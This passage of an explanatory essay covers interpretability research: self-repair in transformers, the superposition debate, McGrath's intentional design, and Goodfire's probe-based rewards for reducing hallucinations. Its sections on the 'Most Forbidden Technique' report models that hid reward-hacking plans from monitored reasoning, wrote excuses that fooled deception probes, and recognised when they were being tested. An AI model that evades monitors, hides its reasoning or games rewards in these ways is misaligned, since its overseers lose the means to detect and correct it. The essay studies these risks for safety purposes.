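Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between with a median error of 9% of each part's range. A part that switched on at a threshold would instead have shown a flat stretch and then a rise. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

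The rule is also consistent with Gong's dormant heads. A head with an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −0.5 contributes zero in the intact model, so it looks irrelevant, but it contributes 0.5 once the signal is removed. Some backup heads may be ones whose own contribution happens to be cancelled by the γ term in the intact model.

I doubt Ahmad and colleagues' claim that counterweights explain all self-repair. They tested 81 parts, chosen because they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and 13 of these had no reliable slope. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports two responses that behave differently. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the backup response grew as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, while copy suppression faded almost to nothing. They then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected later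 heads. The copy-suppressing heads still responded to this but the backup heads did not, so the signal must reach the backup heads by another route.

Counterweights make McGrath's puzzle less puzzling because they act on every prompt, whereas a backup used only after a failure that never comes looks like a waste of parameters. We still need to explain why training builds parts that oppose the model's leading answer. They may recalibrate the model's predictions, a possibility the Hydra paper lists among its open questions. Natural dropout remains a conjecture, and Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour iterative inference, in which successive layers refine a running guess, so later layers naturally supply some of what an earlier one left out.

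### Which parts should researchers study?

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers in the Hydra study, though they thought layers were probably too coarse a unit. They didn't think research on superposition, the overlapping of features across neurons, had yet shown how to divide layers into better units. They also warned that neurons in the erasing MLP layers might have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because these neurons respond to the model's internal computations. For example, a neuron that suppressed whatever the model was about to output would be active on texts about baseball, opera and Brazil, which have no subject in common.

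Nick Cammarata is much more optimistic in his Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. He helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, and now argues that he and others misread it. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that they share, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). In another case, a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons so that later neurons could reassemble it. When Cammarata looked again, he found that no later neuron did so.

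He also retrained the network with a different architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. This is good evidence that the original network's neurons didn't have to be so hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish what happens inside language models.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90% of the halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says this estimate depends on what counts as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found good short explanations for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to the essay *superposition is not just neuron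 polysemanticity*. The 90% and 1.7% figures aren't comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all changed.

McGrath describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization: a neuron starts detecting something related to what it already detects, then extends from there again. The neuron makes sense if you know this history, but someone who saw only the finished network could reasonably have concluded that it responded to unrelated things.

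Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far, and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

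McGrath co-authored the technical paper that followed in November (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* argues that neurons are usable units in their own right, and that first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, makes interpretability harder. In his 2024 podcast interview, McGrath had said that most neurons turned out not to stand for anything in particular. The paper is more careful than Cammarata's essay and accepts that some neurons really do have unrelated meanings.

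The paper partly answers Potts, because it includes tests. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then described each neuron they studied. In a fairly easy test, another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated token by token from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron.

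Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by what activates it and what later neurons do with its output, and treat the subject of the text as secondary. This is a reasonable response to the Hydra paper's warning, because an eraser can have a clear function even if the texts that activate it have nothing in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the token "John" in unrelated contexts, both when the model has to name the writer of a Gospel and when it has to name John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

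The evidence that only a few neurons matter at a time is weaker than the 92.2% suggests. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the team left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear label, explaining what the model does on a single token would mean combining a lot of labels.

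The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the methods tested on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These are closer to the unexpected behaviour that safety researchers most want to explain.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition does exist in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could interpret individual neurons but would still need other tools for the residual stream, the running sum that connects them.

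Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because knowing what each part does is different from knowing how the parts work together. In the GPT-2 example, researchers could correctly label all three main heads as copying the name "Mary" and still fail to predict that removing them would change the margin by only 0.28.

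## Can interpretability guide what a model learns in training?

McGrath wants to use interpretability to explain finished networks, and also while a network is still learning. He set out this plan, called intentional design, in Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

McGrath begins the essay by criticizing how developers train models now. They choose data and an objective, train the model, test it, change something and train again. They don't see what any single example taught the model, so when they find an unwanted behavior, they have to guess where it came from. McGrath compares this to open-loop control, which works like a heater on a timer. He wants a closed loop, like a heater with a thermostat, in which developers use interpretability to see where training is heading and correct it during the run.

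### The pirate example

McGrath gives the example of texts that work through simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. With ordinary training, the developer can't teach one without the other.

To separate them, McGrath used a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, such as "pirate speech", and scored how strongly the text pushed on each one:

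$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens, f_i(t) is how active feature i is at token t, d_i is the feature's direction, and g_t is the direction in which training pushes the activations at that token (the negative gradient of the loss). For example, a single token might have two features, each with an activation of 1, whose directions are (1, 0) for arithmetic and (0, 1) for pirate speech. If g_t is (0.3, 0.6), arithmetic scores 0.3 and pirate speech 0.6, so by this measure the model learns twice as much pirate speech as arithmetic from the example.

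In the real breakdown, the text also strengthened features for phrases beginning with "So" and for encouraging language, which have nothing to do with either lesson.

With a list like this, a developer could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and a language model could match the request to the labels, discard the pirate features and keep the arithmetic ones. McGrath also imagines a language model doing this for every example, guided by a written constitution. A sentence of feedback carries much more information than the single number a human rating usually provides in training.

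McGrath concedes that the pirate problem has ordinary solutions. A developer could write pirate and plain answers to the same sums and train the model to prefer the plain ones. But that only works if the developer knows which lesson to exclude. He points to work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on bad code or bad medical advice became malicious in general. Few people would have thought to prepare paired examples against that. Seeing the lesson as the model learns it would help if the features are labeled accurately, and the dispute over superposition is partly about whether they are.

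### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The obvious approach is to subtract the pirate part of the push:

$$g'=g-(g\cdot d)\,d$$

In the example, this leaves (0.3, 0), which looks like pure arithmetic, but McGrath says the method works very poorly in practice. The text still contains pirate words, so the model can still lower its loss by predicting them, and parts throughout the network support pirate speech. If the developer blocks one direction at one layer, gradient descent still trains the model to use pirate speech through other parts of the network.

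McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent, or fighting "backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes). He would rather change what the data teach. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of inoculation prompting, a method against reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored). During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting flaws is fine. When the model then does so, it is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to ignore them.

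Applying the same idea to the pirate text shows why this could work. With the usual loss, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 minus the probability that the model already gives it. If the model gives "Arr" a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a prompt asking for pirate speech raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The model then learns little about pirate speech from the example, but it still has to learn the sums.

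Inoculation prompting is still open-loop, as McGrath says, because the developer writes one prompt in advance and applies it to all the data. Intentional design would need a method that chooses among the lessons in each example. McGrath writes that such algorithms exist, but he doesn't describe one in the essay or report a result for the pirate text. He said on the podcast that Goodfire was being "cagey" for commercial reasons, and because it wanted to be able to back out if a technique turned out to be dangerous. That may be sensible, but it means readers can't judge the central step of intentional design.

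### Using probes to reward a model

Goodfire's first published experiment is simpler than the pirate example and doesn't edit the gradient. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues, including McGrath, tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

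Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers, but checking a biography means looking up dozens of claims. The team did this once and used the results to train probes that could do the job with little effort from then on.

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. It answered questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, searched the web and labelled Gemma's claims as supported or not. The team held out 999 prompts for the final test, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work.

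The system has four probes. One finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so. The other two probes grade these passages, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. The reward is a product:

$$r=\text{legibility}\times\text{relevance}\times p$$

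where p is the probe's estimate of the chance that the passage properly deals with the false claim. The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance. Because the three numbers are multiplied, gibberish that happens to please the probe earns very little.

A model's activations can mark a claim as false while the model goes on making it. McGrath's explanation is that people make things up all the time in the text models learn from, so models learn to represent this. Models also need to be able to write fiction, and later training may not make it clear enough when they should stick to facts.

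### What the 58% consists of

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations with the whole system, in which Gemma writes 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim and the probes help choose the best. The paper's breakdown works out as follows for every 100 hallucinations by the original model.

| Stage | Hallucinations left |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 100 |
| Trained Gemma, with no probes running | 90 |
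| After the effect of earlier corrections on later text | 55 |
| After corrections and withdrawals of the claims themselves | 42 |

The largest gain comes from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it. This keeps Gemma from building on its first mistake, and having corrections in the text so far also seems to make later mistakes less likely. Without the additional training, the original Gemma with the same monitoring and inline corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, about half the headline figure.

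The 10% is the clearest evidence that interpretability changed what the model learned. Training also made Gemma better at correcting itself, so the training's contribution to the full system is larger than 10% but much smaller than 58%.

When the detection probe ran during the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probe caught, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

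Gemma made about as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not cut its errors by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems to have stayed the same.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less. The score on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Goodfire reported "no degradation" in its summary, and McGrath told the podcast that the changes were almost certainly noise. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the team ran the full test, the model got about 280 more questions wrong, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop is small, but awkward for a method meant to improve factual accuracy.

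Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800, or 90 times less. This comparison doesn't establish that training with the probes works as well as training with Gemini would have.

### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

The worst way to use a probe in training is to backpropagate through it. The gradients would show exactly how to move the model's activations to change the probe's reading, and training could change that reading without changing what the model writes. McGrath called this method an "extremely bad idea".

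Goodfire instead ran the reward probes on a frozen copy, the original Gemma with weights that never change. The student model writes a passage, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. In its simplest form, the update to the student's weights θ is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the student gives to passage y, and r̄ is the average reward. If a passage earns 0.8 and the average is 0.5, training makes it more likely. If it earns 0.2, training makes it less likely. The reward enters only as a number, so the update has no information about how to shift activations to fool the probe. And since the probe never sees the student's activations, shifting them wouldn't help anyway.

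The student can therefore raise its reward only by changing its text. It could write better corrections, or learn phrases that mislead the frozen copy. McGrath is betting that better corrections are easier to learn.

### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz calls training an AI with interpretability techniques the Most Forbidden Technique. He says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on what a tool reveals about how the model produced it. Training against the tool teaches the model to evade it, so developers lose a way to notice misbehaviour when they most need it. Benson (2026) raised this problem on the forum LessWrong in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly.

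An experiment Labenz described on the podcast is good evidence for the worry. OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed plans to reward hack. The model hacked less at first, but with more training the hacking came back and the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning. A developer who stopped checking after the early results would have thought the problem was solved.

McGrath accepts that naive methods fail like this. His first reply is the frozen copy, and his second is to use some interpretability tools for training and keep others for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would suit. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once, before release, so the testing tools could be slower, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals at length.

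This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on the two sets of tools failing in different ways. McGrath admits in a footnote that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent things. If training pushed a model towards representations that break it, all of those tools could miss the same problem. He has more hope for flexible tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He says all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

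### How far the experiment answers the objection

The hallucination experiment gives some evidence that using the frozen copy works. After training, the team ran the reward probes on the student's own activations and compared the results with those from the frozen copy. The probes identified successful corrections and withdrawals about equally well from either model's activations, so the student had not learned to evade the probes. The comparison used a single seed.

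The detection probe also still worked on the trained model, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Prasad and colleagues never trained for or against its signal. Only the two grading probes supplied rewards, so only they were under the pressure Mowshowitz worries about.

The experiment also stopped before the pressure became extreme. McGrath said that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it subverted the probe. He took some comfort from this, but it leaves open what a model would have done if it had stayed coherent under more pressure.

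Hallucinations are also an unusually favourable case. A model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit what it doesn't, and a developer can check the result on the web. McGrath thinks it implausible that the student learned to fool Gemini's web searches as well. He is probably right about tricks that look deliberate, but Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the same mistake, and the resulting errors would have counted as successes in the test. The team audited labels by hand to reduce this risk.

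Deception would be a much harder case, because no web search can establish what a model intends. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, reviews the wider evidence. It includes a study by the research organisation FAR AI, also cited by McGrath, in which models sometimes learned to write persuasive excuses for cheating that got past the probe. Stronger penalties, combined with training that kept the model closer to its original style, made honest behaviour more likely. The review concludes that training on a model's internals can be acceptable if developers keep some independent measures out of the training.

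The FAR AI study also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, could make deception probes less accurate. Mowshowitz's rule of keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will still work afterwards. McGrath's reserved test tools could also become less accurate, even if no one trains against them. Researchers could still detect the cheating with a new probe fitted after training, which suggests that test tools need refitting to each finished model.

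McGrath doesn't think the method is ready for the most capable models. He told the podcast that developers should first run auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, to make sure the training hasn't made flaws harder to detect. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. Both spoke eight months before Goodfire agreed to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Monitoring a run is compatible with their caution as long as the readings aren't used as rewards. Debugging is less clear-cut, because researchers who keep adjusting a run until a tool detects no problems are also selecting for models that pass its checks, though much more slowly than if they used the readings as rewards.

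Some people in AI safety also worry that interpretability will help companies build AI that improves itself, and so speed up the race to superintelligence. McGrath says that Goodfire isn't trying to do this, and that it wants to learn from existing specialised scientific models and to speed up alignment methods because other companies are racing anyway. But others can use the methods too, whatever Goodfire intends. A reward that costs 90 times less is attractive to anyone training a model, and the paper proposes applying the same method to other tasks that are expensive to check.

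### Training results as a measure of progress

McGrath thinks intentional design would also help interpretability itself, because researchers lack a good way to tell whether the field is improving. They can measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, but it is hard to say how much a slightly better score matters. He proposes judging the tools by whether they can make training produce the desired result. Researchers could then show that even a partial understanding is useful, and each improvement in the tools should show up as better control over training.

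Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view two months earlier, in December 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. *A Pragmatic Vision* lists self-repair, which McGrath had studied at DeepMind, as one of the obstacles.

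The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's decision, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

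DeepMind and McGrath agree that researchers should judge interpretability by what it can do, but they differ on how much understanding the work will need. DeepMind has given sparse autoencoders a lower priority and tells researchers to try the simplest method first. McGrath expects that developers will need to know much more about a network's circuits, and how those circuits change during training, before they can choose which complex behaviours the network learns from each example.

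So far, Goodfire's published result fits DeepMind's approach better than McGrath's larger ambition. The probes give Gemma feedback on whether it has fixed a claim, but they don't explain how it stores facts or why it invents them. Training results can therefore show whether a tool is useful, but they are a poor measure of how well researchers understand the model. Even to prove useful, the tool has to beat simpler methods. An obvious one here would be to train Gemma directly on the successful corrections that Gemini had already identified for the probes.
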